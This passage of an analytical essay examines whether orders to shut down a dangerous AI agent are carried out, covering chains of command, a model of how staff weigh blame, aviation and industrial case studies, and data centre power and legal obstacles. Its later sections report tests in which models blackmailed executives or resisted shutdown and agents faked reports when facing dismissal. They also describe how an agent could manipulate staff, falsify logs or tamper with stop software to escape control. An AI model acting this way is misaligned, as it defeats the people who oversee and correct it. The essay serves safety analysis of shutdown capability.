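An instruction can also pass through every level but lose part of its content on the way. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1967) modelled this loss to explain why firms do not grow indefinitely. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies, and assumed that the losses compound from one level to the next.

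*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) extends the model and gives an example. If 90% of a senior manager's instructions reach the middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker, the worker receives 85.5% of the original. If the same fraction a survives every handoff, a^(n−1) of the original reaches the last of n levels. The official's order passes through five people (n = 5), so a 10% loss at each handoff would leave about 66% of it.

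Suppose the official wants the agent cut off, the contents of the machines' memory kept for investigators, and the building's other customers left alone. The lawyer leaves out the investigation because it is confidential. The operations manager writes a ticket that lists racks but doesn't mention memory. The technician hears "take down rack 14" and switches the rack off, which stops the agent but erases the evidence, even though nobody has disobeyed. Williamson expected some loss of this kind even when subordinates fully share their superiors' aims, and more when they don't.

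Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or an argument along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, although the participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In another chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a cat. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn report that later experiments found the same thing.

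Bartlett's participants lost the kind of detail that a customer's name or a rack number represents. Unlike them, data centre staff can check the original, provided that somebody attaches the order to the ticket. A technician who reads that investigators need the machine's memory will probably ring back before switching it off.

Economists have disagreed about how much these losses matter. Calvo and Wellisz argued that the losses don't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when a supervisor is monitoring them, but van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn regard this result as refuted. Either way, unpredictable monitoring suits people who do the same job every day, whereas shutdown orders are rare, so someone has to check that each one is carried out.

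Williamson's fraction also cannot exceed one, so the model has no place for over-compliance such as Anthropic's in June.

### Unclear orders and unwelcome orders

So far most of the failures have been mistakes. In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), Richard Matland separated ambiguity about what a policy requires from conflict over whether to do it. Both make a policy hard to carry out. When there is little of either, Matland calls the process administrative implementation. Staff receive clear instructions, have what they need to carry them out, and do so. The chain arithmetic fits this case best.

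"Isolate" is an ambiguous instruction. The technician could pull the cables that connect the racks to the internet, but the customer may also have a private link to machines in another building. Isolating an agent should also include revoking its credentials, which probably nobody in the data centre can do. If everyone wants to help, the result is what Matland calls experimental implementation. Technicians at two sites could receive the same order, do different things and both believe they had isolated the agent. A phone call to the official might be enough to fix this.

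An order to disconnect every network cable from racks 14 to 19 by 10 p.m. leaves much less to interpret. But the owner may not want to obey if the customer pays a large share of the building's rent under a contract that promises no interruptions. Matland calls this political implementation, in which the outcome depends on who has more power. The official then needs a penalty larger than the owner's loss, or a network company willing to cut the connection from outside, rather than better wording.

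An order can also be both ambiguous and contested, which in Matland's scheme leads to symbolic implementation. The result then depends on the strength of local coalitions, as *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016) summarises the argument. For example, in 1955 the US Supreme Court called for school desegregation to proceed "with all deliberate speed". Southern states used the vague wording to justify delay, and many did not integrate their schools on any substantial scale until the late 1960s. An owner who wants to keep a valuable customer could treat "isolate" in the same way, by unplugging one cable and having the company's lawyer argue that the order required no more.

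When nothing happens after an order, the official has to find out whether the staff are confused or unwilling. Threatening confused staff with fines may lead them to shut down far more than necessary. Explaining the order again to an owner who already understands it gives the agent more time.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of AI incidents found no stop in about 80% of them, which suggests that people seldom give a shutdown order that could then be passed from hand to hand. The incidents date from 2003 to 2026 and come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the rest, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether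 a stop would have been feasible. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

In 972 of the remaining incidents, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its own product. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and automatic cutoffs stopped 32. Agency and court orders together stopped the system in about 8% of these incidents.

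The 80% figure depends partly on a strict definition of a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts the incident as not stopped because the harm was over by then.

In 506 of the 972 cases, a technical means of stopping the system existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use, so there was no order to pass down. This number depends on one coding rule, which counts harms from AI-generated content such as deepfakes as legal gaps. Platforms cannot reliably screen out such content in advance, so another researcher might reasonably call many of these gaps technical.

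In another 126 cases the technology was missing, so a technician who received an order would have had no technical means of carrying it out. Of the 35 gaps involving highly autonomous systems, 30 were of this kind. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents like the one in the data centre.

That leaves 340 cases in which a stop was available and nobody used it. These are the closest in the data to a failure by frontline staff, but they cannot be used to test the chain arithmetic, because Perez's categories do not separate people who ignored an order from people who never received one. The number is also uncertain. The two models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents, compared with 80% on what had stopped the system, and Perez resolved the disagreements. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the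 coding in five.

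## How the person at the switch decides whether to act

Perez's data does not show why nobody used the available stop in those 340 cases. Some people probably never noticed the harm, while others may have noticed it and left the system running. Anyone who notices harm risks blame whether or not they stop the system, and a simple model shows how those risks can lead a sensible person to do nothing.

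### A model of the choice

The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented. An engineer at an AI company suspects that an agent is breaking into other firms' systems. She puts the probability that a stop is warranted at p. If the danger is real and she leaves the agent running, she expects blame B. If there is no danger and she stops it anyway, she expects blame W for a wrongful stop. If she has also been told to stop it, disobeying carries a penalty S, which she will suffer with probability q. "Blame" here covers anything she would rather avoid, including a reprimand, a lawsuit, angry colleagues and her own regret.

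Leaving the agent running costs her pB + qS on average. Stopping it costs her (1 − p)W. She stops it when stopping is cheaper, which works out as:

p > (W − qS) / (B + W)

The right-hand side is her threshold, or how sure she has to be before she acts.

| Situation | B | W | qS | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for disobeying | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Expected penalty of 40 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0.22 |
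| No penalty, but legal protection for honest mistakes | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.17 |

With no penalty for failing to act, the person at the switch must be 44% sure that the order is correct before she will stop the agent. An expected penalty (qS) of 40 halves that threshold to 22%. Legal protection that cuts W from 80 to 20 lowers the threshold slightly more than that, with no penalty at all. If W stays at 80 and qS reaches 80, the threshold falls to zero, and she will stop the agent even if she is certain that the order is a mistake.

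Her threshold can be far from the one the public would want. Suppose a dangerous agent would do 1,000 units of harm to other people, while a wrongful stop would do 80 units of harm overall. The public would then want her to act whenever the chance of danger is above about 7% (80/1,080). But her employer can do no more than sack her, so her own B stays at 100 however much harm the agent does, and at a 20% chance of danger she leaves it running.

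Raising the personal stakes of both choices doesn't help. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. If an engineer in that position faces twice the blame either way (B = 200 and W = 160), her threshold without a penalty is still 0.44. With the same expected penalty of 40, her threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.33 because the penalty is now smaller relative to the blame.

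### The option of waiting

In practice, the engineer can usually phone someone or look at more logs before deciding, an option left out so far. Suppose that half an hour of checking would tell her for certain whether the agent is dangerous. If it is, she will take some blame for the harm it did in the meantime, say 20. Her expected loss is therefore 20p if she waits and 80(1 − p) if she stops the agent now, so she stops it now only if p is above 0.8.

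So the engineer would act at 44% sure if forced to decide, but if she is allowed to check, she will wait until she is 80% sure. She also prefers waiting to ignoring the agent for good, since 20 is less than 100.

In practice, checks are often inconclusive. If each half hour of checking has only an even chance of producing an answer, the engineer's threshold for stopping the system immediately falls to about 0.67. If she is 60% sure, she will still wait, and if she learns nothing, she will have the same reasons to wait again.

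The blame she expects for waiting may be much smaller than the harm waiting does. Few employers punish someone for making a phone call, but an agent might copy itself to other machines in the first half hour. If she expected as much blame for a delay as for doing nothing, her threshold would return to 0.44. A penalty of 40 for being late, added to the original 20, would lower it to 0.4.

### Standing rules and direct orders

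An engineer may have to stop a system under a standing rule or a direct order. Under a standing rule, she has to recognise a given sign herself and act on it. If she lets it pass, often nobody will find out, so q is small. A direct order to stop a particular system today is some evidence that the danger is real, which raises p. Someone is waiting for the result, which raises q. The order also lowers W, because she can say afterwards that she was only following instructions.

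The model therefore predicts that people will follow direct orders more often than standing rules. There is no good test of this for AI systems, but other fields have evidence on how often people follow each.

### Pilots who land anyway

Commercial aviation has one of the clearest standing rules for stopping. An approach is "unstable" if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, off its path, descending too quickly or not set up for landing. Most airlines then require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

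Flight crews are required to go around (abandon the landing) when an approach is unstable, but they almost never do. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, put compliance at about 3%. Unstable approaches make up 3.5 to 4% of the total, so in 10,000 attempted landings, up to 400 would be unstable and crews would go around in only about 12 of those.

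To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots from around the world. About half had both gone around from an unstable approach and landed from one in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to describe either their last such go-around or their last such landing.

| Average answer | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
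| The instability was risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Company reprimands pilots for landing unstable | 50% | 45% |
| Company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| We made the right decision (out of 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Few of these pilots thought they would get into trouble for going around, so W was low, at least as far as the company was concerned. About half thought their company reprimanded people for landing from an unstable approach. Under the model, pilots with these beliefs should have a low threshold and go around often. The groups differed mainly in how dangerous they thought the situation was, which corresponds to p.

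Some of that difference was real, since pilots who recalled going around were more likely to have met wind shear (20% versus 13%) or poor visibility (19% versus 10%). Memory may explain some of the rest. The events had happened about three years earlier on average, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as milder than it was.

But the pilots also disagreed with the rule. When the researchers asked them to use their own judgement instead of company policy, they said the aircraft should be on its path by about 800 feet, and that they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet. The Foundation's guidance for instrument landings set the limit at 1,000 feet. Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, and crews learn from each one that they can ignore the rule.

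Besides exposing pilots to blame, a go-around takes work, delays the passengers and carries its own risks. Crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, in about one in ten go-arounds. Still, pilots who had landed anyway tended to agree that they had made the wrong decision (4.15 out of 6, against 1.43 for those who went around). They seem not to have foreseen this regret when it could still have changed their minds.

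An AI company could easily write a rule with the same weakness. If engineers have to stop any agent that opens an account outside an approved list, most of the agents they stop will be doing something harmless, and after a few months the engineers may start to let them run. Compliance could be better than the airline industry's 3%, because pausing a software agent is usually easier to undo than a go-around, but pilots have the advantage of training and an unambiguous trigger. A couple of airlines told the researchers that their own compliance was close to 100%, so human nature alone doesn't explain the industry's low rate.

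### When people may stop but no rule says they must

In the escalator accident that killed Steven McCluskey, riders were allowed to press the stop button but had no duty to. According to press reports that Perez cites, two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on. They had evidently seen that something was wrong, but they might not have known about the button, or it might not have occurred to them that they were allowed to press it.

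Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time the person ahead of her pressed the stop button (WHDH, 2026), and she escaped with an injured hand. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February.

The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are too few to show it. McCluskey's death had been in the news for months, which was itself publicity. McCluskey also fell shortly before five in the morning, and the second accident may have happened next to a more alert stranger. A case from Washington points to another explanation, which is that guards know responding is their job, while a passer-by has to work out whether it is anyone's job. When a rider fell face first in May 2026, security staff at the foot of the escalator "moved quickly" to turn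 it off, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026).

Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It accepted slower rescues to prevent wrongful stops, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled someone.

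Trained managers on offshore oil platforms may have the authority to stop production but lose money by using it, as happened near Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform connected by pipeline to others nearby. An explosion started a fire there on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died (Hansard 1990). Piper's own production stopped, but managers on the neighbouring platforms kept producing after they heard of the emergency. Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha*, a teaching text, attributes this to company pressure to maintain production.

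Each manager controlled the shutdown of his own platform, BTW Media points out, and nobody on Piper could do it for him. The managers' platforms needed rehearsed rules for responding to a disaster on a neighbouring platform. Without such rules, a manager had to weigh a certain loss of production against a danger to people on another platform, whose condition he could not check. Waiting for news would have looked reasonable, as it does in the model.

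It is less clear how many lives an earlier stop would have saved. According to the timeline in The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, a high-pressure gas line from a neighbouring platform, Tartan, burst only twenty minutes after the first explosion, and the line to another, Claymore, burst an hour after that. Sylvester-Evans (1990) explained that the Claymore line already held gas at about 1,000 pounds per square inch because operators had filled it before a change in how Piper was running. Halting production would not have emptied it. Stopping an AI agent could leave a similar hazard in place, because it does not cancel the instructions the agent has already sent to other machines.

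Knight Capital's staff had less excuse to think the problem was somebody else's. Knight, an American trading firm, handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, described what happened in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. When the firm installed new software in the summer of 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which still held an old, unused function. When the market opened on 1 August, that function began sending orders and didn't stop.

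Knight's system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but these were not designed as alarms and staff did not usually read them.

Staff tried to find and fix the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse because the old function then started on those servers too. The Commission found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through such an incident.

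Knight's staff were trying to repair the system, not shirking. Engineers usually prefer a repair to a shutdown because it promises to end the harm without an outage. The order does not record whether anyone feared being blamed for switching the system off, so it can't confirm the model's account of motives. It does show how much money a firm can lose while its staff search for the cause. Engineers who find an AI agent misbehaving will also want to understand it before shutting it down, and it may be harder to understand than old trading code.

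### Orders given over the telephone

At Yale in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on direct orders. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In one version, with the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the strongest shock.

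In another version, the experimenter gave the first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by telephone. Only nine volunteers went to the end. Several others carried on but gave weaker shocks than he had asked for, and some assured him that they were raising the voltage when they were using the lowest switch on the board. Milgram found that when the experimenter could no longer persuade people by telephone, he could often get them to continue by coming back into the room.

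In the model, volunteers are more likely to disobey an experimenter who gives orders by telephone because he cannot see what they are doing, so the chance of being caught, q, falls almost to zero. Refusing him is also easier when he is not in the room. Most shutdown orders will reach the person at the switch by telephone, email or work ticket, and the official who gave the order will not be there to see which cables that person unplugs.

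One weakness of the comparison is that Milgram's volunteers heard someone apparently in pain, and disobeying was the decent thing to do. Distance let them act on their reluctance, but a technician who disconnects a rack in a data centre hears no one suffering and might feel much less reluctance, at least when there is no reason to think the order is wrong.

Gina Perry, who listened to recordings of Milgram's experiments, reported that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than Milgram's published account suggested. In a 2020 reanalysis of Milgram's records, Perry and colleagues found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real tended to be less obedient. Some of those who went to the end may have guessed that nobody was getting hurt. The figure of 26 in 40 is therefore a poor guide to how often people obey. These problems don't as easily explain the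 difference between the two versions of the experiment, though each had only 40 volunteers.

The wording of an order may also affect whether people obey it. Milgram's experimenter had four set replies for a volunteer who hesitated, and the last was "You have no other choice, you must go on." Jerry Burger and colleagues, studying a partial repeat of the experiment, reported in 2011 that nobody who heard this reply continued. People went along with requests that appealed to the needs of the experiment but refused a plain command. Volunteers who heard the fourth reply had already resisted three times, so the wording may not have been the cause. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea that a blunter order will get a reluctant engineer to comply.

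### Workers who disagree with the policy

Research on public employees suggests that their own view of the work matters more than the desire to avoid blame, which is the worker's motive in the model. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates asked why American officials do what their superiors want. They distinguished officials who avoid work because they would rather do something else from those who hold back because they object to the policy. They used "sabotage" to mean work that actively undermines the policy.

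Brehm and Gates used surveys of federal employees and observations of police officers and social workers. They found that most of these people worked hard, even though supervisors could rarely watch them closely and the expected penalty for slacking was therefore small. Supervision did little to explain their effort. Their colleagues' behavior and their own views of the job explained more.

This is reassuring when public servants believe in their work, but it could be a problem at an AI company, where many engineers joined to build the system they are ordered to switch off. If their own views matter more than supervision, a distant official's threat may do little to hurry them. But engineers' views differ. Perez notes that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publicly called for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research. An official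 who wants a quick shutdown may therefore find support inside the company.

Lars Tummers, a Dutch scholar of public administration, has studied what makes professionals turn against a policy they have to carry out. Tummers calls the condition policy alienation and divides it into two parts. Powerlessness is the feeling of having no influence over the policy or how to apply it. Meaninglessness is the feeling that the policy does no good for society or the professional's own clients.

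Tummers tested these ideas by surveying nearly 500 Dutch healthcare professionals about a system their government had introduced to pay for treatment according to diagnosis. Those who saw no benefit for society or their patients were less willing to implement it. Their opinion of the policy's content explained more of their willingness than their organisation or personality did.

Anthropic's engineers probably saw little point in the June order, because their company disputed the reason for it, but they withdrew the models within hours. Tummers' respondents lived with a policy for years, so their resentment had time to affect how they worked. An engineer who thinks an order is pointless may follow it for one evening but become less careful about it by the third month.

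### Pressure from customers, colleagues and the AI itself

Customers are likely to push the engineer towards leaving the system on. A customer whose service has gone down knows whom to call and will complain within minutes. The firms that a rogue agent is breaking into may not know that they are victims, let alone which engineer could help them. The engineer therefore hears about W straight away but doesn't see most of the evidence for B.

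Blajev and Curtis found only weak evidence of such pressure among pilots. Those who recalled an unstable landing rated the influence of commercial pressures, such as passengers' connections, on their decision at 1.60 out of 4, compared with 1.43 among those who recalled going around. Pressure from the company to land made no measurable difference. Pilots may not like to admit that these pressures swayed them, so the true effect could be larger.

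Colleagues seem to matter more. Pilots who had landed anyway reported more pressure from other pilots to land than those who had gone around (1.81 out of 4, against 1.55). Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. A crew member is more likely to speak up when the danger is plain, so the prompt may not have caused all of those go-arounds. But having a second engineer on the call to ask whether it is time to stop would take little effort.

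An AI system could also try to influence the person about to switch it off. It might explain the suspicious activity as routine maintenance, which would lower p, or describe the patients who depend on its service, which would raise W. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

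Unlike control room staff, the people in the study were not doing a job with a written procedure and a manager waiting for the result. Most people also already approve of giving to charity, whereas a technician who leaves a dangerous system running may lose their job. The donations do show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe, but it is unknown how far it could talk trained staff out of a shutdown.

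AI models have applied cruder forms of pressure in laboratory tests. In an Anthropic study that Perez describes, researchers placed leading models in a simulated company and threatened to decommission them. The models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs, depending on the model, but the researchers had built the scenario to provoke this. In a different benchmark, which used realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown in about 16% of cases, and such resistance was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour.

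The model can influence the engineer without arguing or threatening by changing what the engineer sees. Perez cites a case study in which AI agents managing money faked their profit reports when they faced dismissal, then overwrote the original data. In other tests, models got past the people checking their work partly because those people had become inattentive and trusting. Perez adds that people tend to defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong, and that their attention fades when they watch a process in which they seldom have to intervene. An engineer who has watched an agent behave well for a year may begin with a very low p.

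How exposed staff are to the model's influence depends on where they work. An engineer at the AI company may well ask the model to explain its own logs, which gives it a chance to influence the engineer's decision. A data centre technician with a rack number and a list of cables has no need to talk to the model.

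## Cutting a data centre's power or network

A technician working from a list of cables may be out of the model's reach, but engineers design data centres to keep the computers running even if a cable, a transformer or the whole electricity grid fails. Anyone who wants to stop the computers has to overcome that design, usually with help from the people who maintain the data centre.

### From the substation to the server

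Electricity normally reaches a large data centre from the utility through one or more substations. Inside, it passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with electronics that keep the voltage steady, and then through breakers to the racks. Most large sites have two such paths, and each server draws on both. If the grid fails, the batteries carry the load while diesel generators start, and an automatic switch then moves the building over to the generators. The backup equipment responds the same way whether a storm or an official cuts the grid supply.

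Someone could cut a data centre's power or network at several points. The times below are rough estimates that assume willing staff and no other emergency at the site.

| Way of stopping | Who can do it | Time once they decide | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the jobs in software | Engineers at the developer or cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Other work on the same model or account |
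| Unplug the network inside the building | Data centre technicians | Minutes, if the records are right | Customers who share the equipment |
| Open the breakers to particular racks | Data centre electricians | Minutes | Everything on those circuits |
| Press an emergency power-off button | Anyone who can reach one | Seconds | The whole room, usually including its cooling |
| Cut the grid supply | The utility's control room or a field crew | Minutes to hours | Perhaps neighbours on the same line, but nothing inside if the backup works |
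| Stop the generators and batteries too | Data centre electricians | Minutes to hours | The whole building |

Ending jobs in software is the most precise method, and companies are trying to automate it. Axios describes layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. In OpenAI's version, one AI system monitors the written-out reasoning of others. However, an agent may have tampered with the software that engineers use to stop it, in which case a screen that lists a job as ended is poor evidence that it has ended.

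Disconnecting a single machine is simple. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article in Scientific American, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, who calls a local cut-off "technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable". A data centre is harder to shut down. If the building has two power paths and an electrician opens the breakers on only one, the servers keep running on the other. If a technician cuts the fibre-optic cables leaving the building, the model keeps running because the thousands of links inside still work.

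Vermeer's main worry is that companies have little incentive to use even a simple switch. He told Hall that shutting down a system costs them money and lets their competitors gain ground.

### Why many data centres have no big red button

An emergency power-off button cuts the electricity to an entire computer room, including the supply from the batteries. It exists mainly for firefighters, who need to know that the equipment has no power before they spray water on it. It would also suit an official who wants to halt an AI system quickly, because they wouldn't need a password or have to know which rack the system is on.

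Data centre operators dislike these buttons for the same reason. Cleaners, contractors and visitors have pressed them by accident, sometimes mistaking them for the door release. A contract that promises 99.99% availability allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. If a room of servers takes eight hours to restart, one mistaken press uses up about nine years of that allowance.

American electrical rules let designers leave the button out if they follow the ordinary wiring rules. Most US states and cities base their rules on the National Electrical Code. Article 645 of the code, which covers computer rooms, lets designers use cheaper and more flexible wiring than the code normally permits, for example under a raised floor, if they install a control that disconnects the computers and the room's cooling.

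The 2011 edition of the code added a second exemption, for what it calls critical operations data systems. These are systems that must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. The last reason could apply to almost any commercial data centre. To use the exemption, an operator must have smoke detection, suitable fire suppression and an approved procedure for cutting off the power and airflow. Qualified staff must also be available at all times to show emergency crews how to do this.

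The exemption replaces a button that anyone can press with a person who knows how to cut the power. An official who telephones at 3 a.m. with a shutdown order should therefore still reach someone who understands the building's electrical system and has a written procedure for switching it off. But the procedure is for fires, and staff who would follow it at once if they smelled smoke may want to speak to a manager first if the only sign of danger is a telephone call.

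### Two hours in Strasbourg

Cutting the power can take a long time even when everyone wants it off. On the night of 9 March 2021, a fire broke out at a Strasbourg data centre owned by the French hosting company OVH (now OVHcloud). According to BEA-RI (2022), France's industrial accident investigation agency, the fire began on the ground floor of one building, spread through all of it and partly destroyed four of the twelve rooms in the building next door.

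The local fire service found that the OVHcloud data centre that burned in 2021 had no general device for cutting off the electricity. According to a summary of the service's findings, *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, technicians from the electricity company arrived at 1:20 a.m. but had trouble disconnecting the site and didn't succeed until 3:28. Even then, the inverters that supply the computers from batteries were still live. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* adds that the first firefighters had met electric arcs more than a metre long around the outer door of the power room. The crews didn't bring the fire under control until about 10 a.m., with the help of a fireboat.

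The two hours it took in Strasbourg are a poor guide to how long a shutdown order would take, because the fire blocked the way to some of the equipment. Technicians who can walk up to a breaker will be much faster. But nobody in Strasbourg questioned whether to cut the power, who had the authority or which building to cut off, and an AI case could raise all three questions before anyone cut the power. The live inverters are more worrying, because they show that the utility could cut off its supply and still leave equipment in the building with power.

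### What happens when the grid connection fails

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, the Brown University white paper, mentions two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, large groups of them have disconnected from the grid at least three times since 2024. According to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, roughly 70 disconnected after a transmission line fault in July 2024, and about 40 switched to their generators after another fault in February 2025. Those 40 had been using more electricity than a million homes.

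The third was much larger. At about 7:55 a.m. on 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing 3.8 gigawatts, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). It was the largest such event in the history of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states. The Russian report *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров»* (ServerNews, 2026) attributes it to a line fault in Ashburn, after which the big cloud companies ran briefly on backup generators.

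These cases are a fair test of what would happen if somebody cut the grid supply to stop a computer, although nobody was trying to do that. The computers switched to other power sources. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, an industry analysis of sites with their own power, reports that a UPS responds in under a second, large batteries respond within seconds, and spare turbines take over within minutes. In laboratory data from the equipment maker Vertiv, which Occam Edge cites, an undersized battery bank drained quickly under an AI workload, but batteries only have to last until the generators start.

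The Virginia events were too short to show much about how long a site can keep running. Many data centres store enough diesel for a day or more and have contracts for further deliveries. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel. Sites like this have no grid connection to cut. Axios cites a count of twelve planned or existing projects that rely mainly on their own power, with a combined announced capacity of 10.6 gigawatts.

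A utility can therefore do little without the building's staff. Staff who are willing to stop the generators could also open the breakers themselves, without involving the utility. If they are unwilling, the machines keep running on generator power. Cutting the grid supply would still put pressure on a defiant owner, since police could turn back the fuel lorries and wait for the generators to run out. That might work against a company that refuses to withdraw a product, but it would be far too slow against an agent that is breaking into hospitals' computer systems.

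### Six rungs, and why the last is weak

Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses and put cutting the grid supply last because it is the least precise and most costly. They also give a reason each response might fail.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
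| 2 | Disconnect the network or revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts and credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
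| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent reaches computers abroad |

The sixth rung matters only when the others have failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The agent may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control.

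Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable agent could cause all four of these failures, even though each seems unlikely and all four would be very unlikely to coincide by chance. The agent could persuade or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the logs that would alarm them, and break into the computers that would carry out the order. The failures would then not be independent, so five safeguards may give little more protection than one.

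However, the argument applies only to a moderately dangerous agent that runs on identifiable hardware and can resist its operator's attempts to stop it, but cannot escape to other machines. Colgan and colleagues set aside threats to civilisation because they think officials might then quickly disregard legal obstacles. They also accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can copy itself to other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

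Such agents may well appear, but the government would still have to find the building where one is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host an agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have produced it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that governments could monitor or restrict computing at data centres without any new technology, but that authorities have to know where the hardware is before they can shut it down.

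The law is the other main obstacle. According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly, and the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently cutting off an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. The agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court issues an order.

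Utilities cut the supply to burning buildings at short notice, and state rules commonly let them disconnect dangerous wiring without warning. An official might persuade a utility to stretch such a rule to cover an AI agent, but the utility's lawyers would see that the wiring was safe and that the customer could sue.

### Powers to disconnect data centres for the sake of the grid

Texas already has what critics call a kill switch in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 amid concern that new data centres would overload the state's grid. According to *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, the mandatory part applies to non-critical customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025. These large customers must accept cuts during firm load shedding,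 when the grid is so short of electricity that operators have to black out ordinary customers as well.

New sites need equipment that lets somebody disconnect them remotely. Data Center Frontier's *Texas Senate Bill 6* reports that the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), can order large customers to reduce their computing, switch to their own generators or lose power altogether. Pillsbury, another law firm, adds that data centres built beside power plants must have a switch that ERCOT controls. Utility Dive also describes a voluntary scheme in which customers using 75 megawatts or more can offer to reduce their power use or switch to backup power when asked.

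This is close to the equipment an official would want for halting an AI system, because a control room could cut the supply without sending anyone to the site. But ERCOT may cut the supply only to protect the grid, and existing data centres don't have to install the equipment. Data Center Frontier also mentions a requirement for 24 hours' notice, which would give an AI agent ample time to move elsewhere. The requirement probably applies to planned reductions, since an operator facing a blackout can't wait a day.

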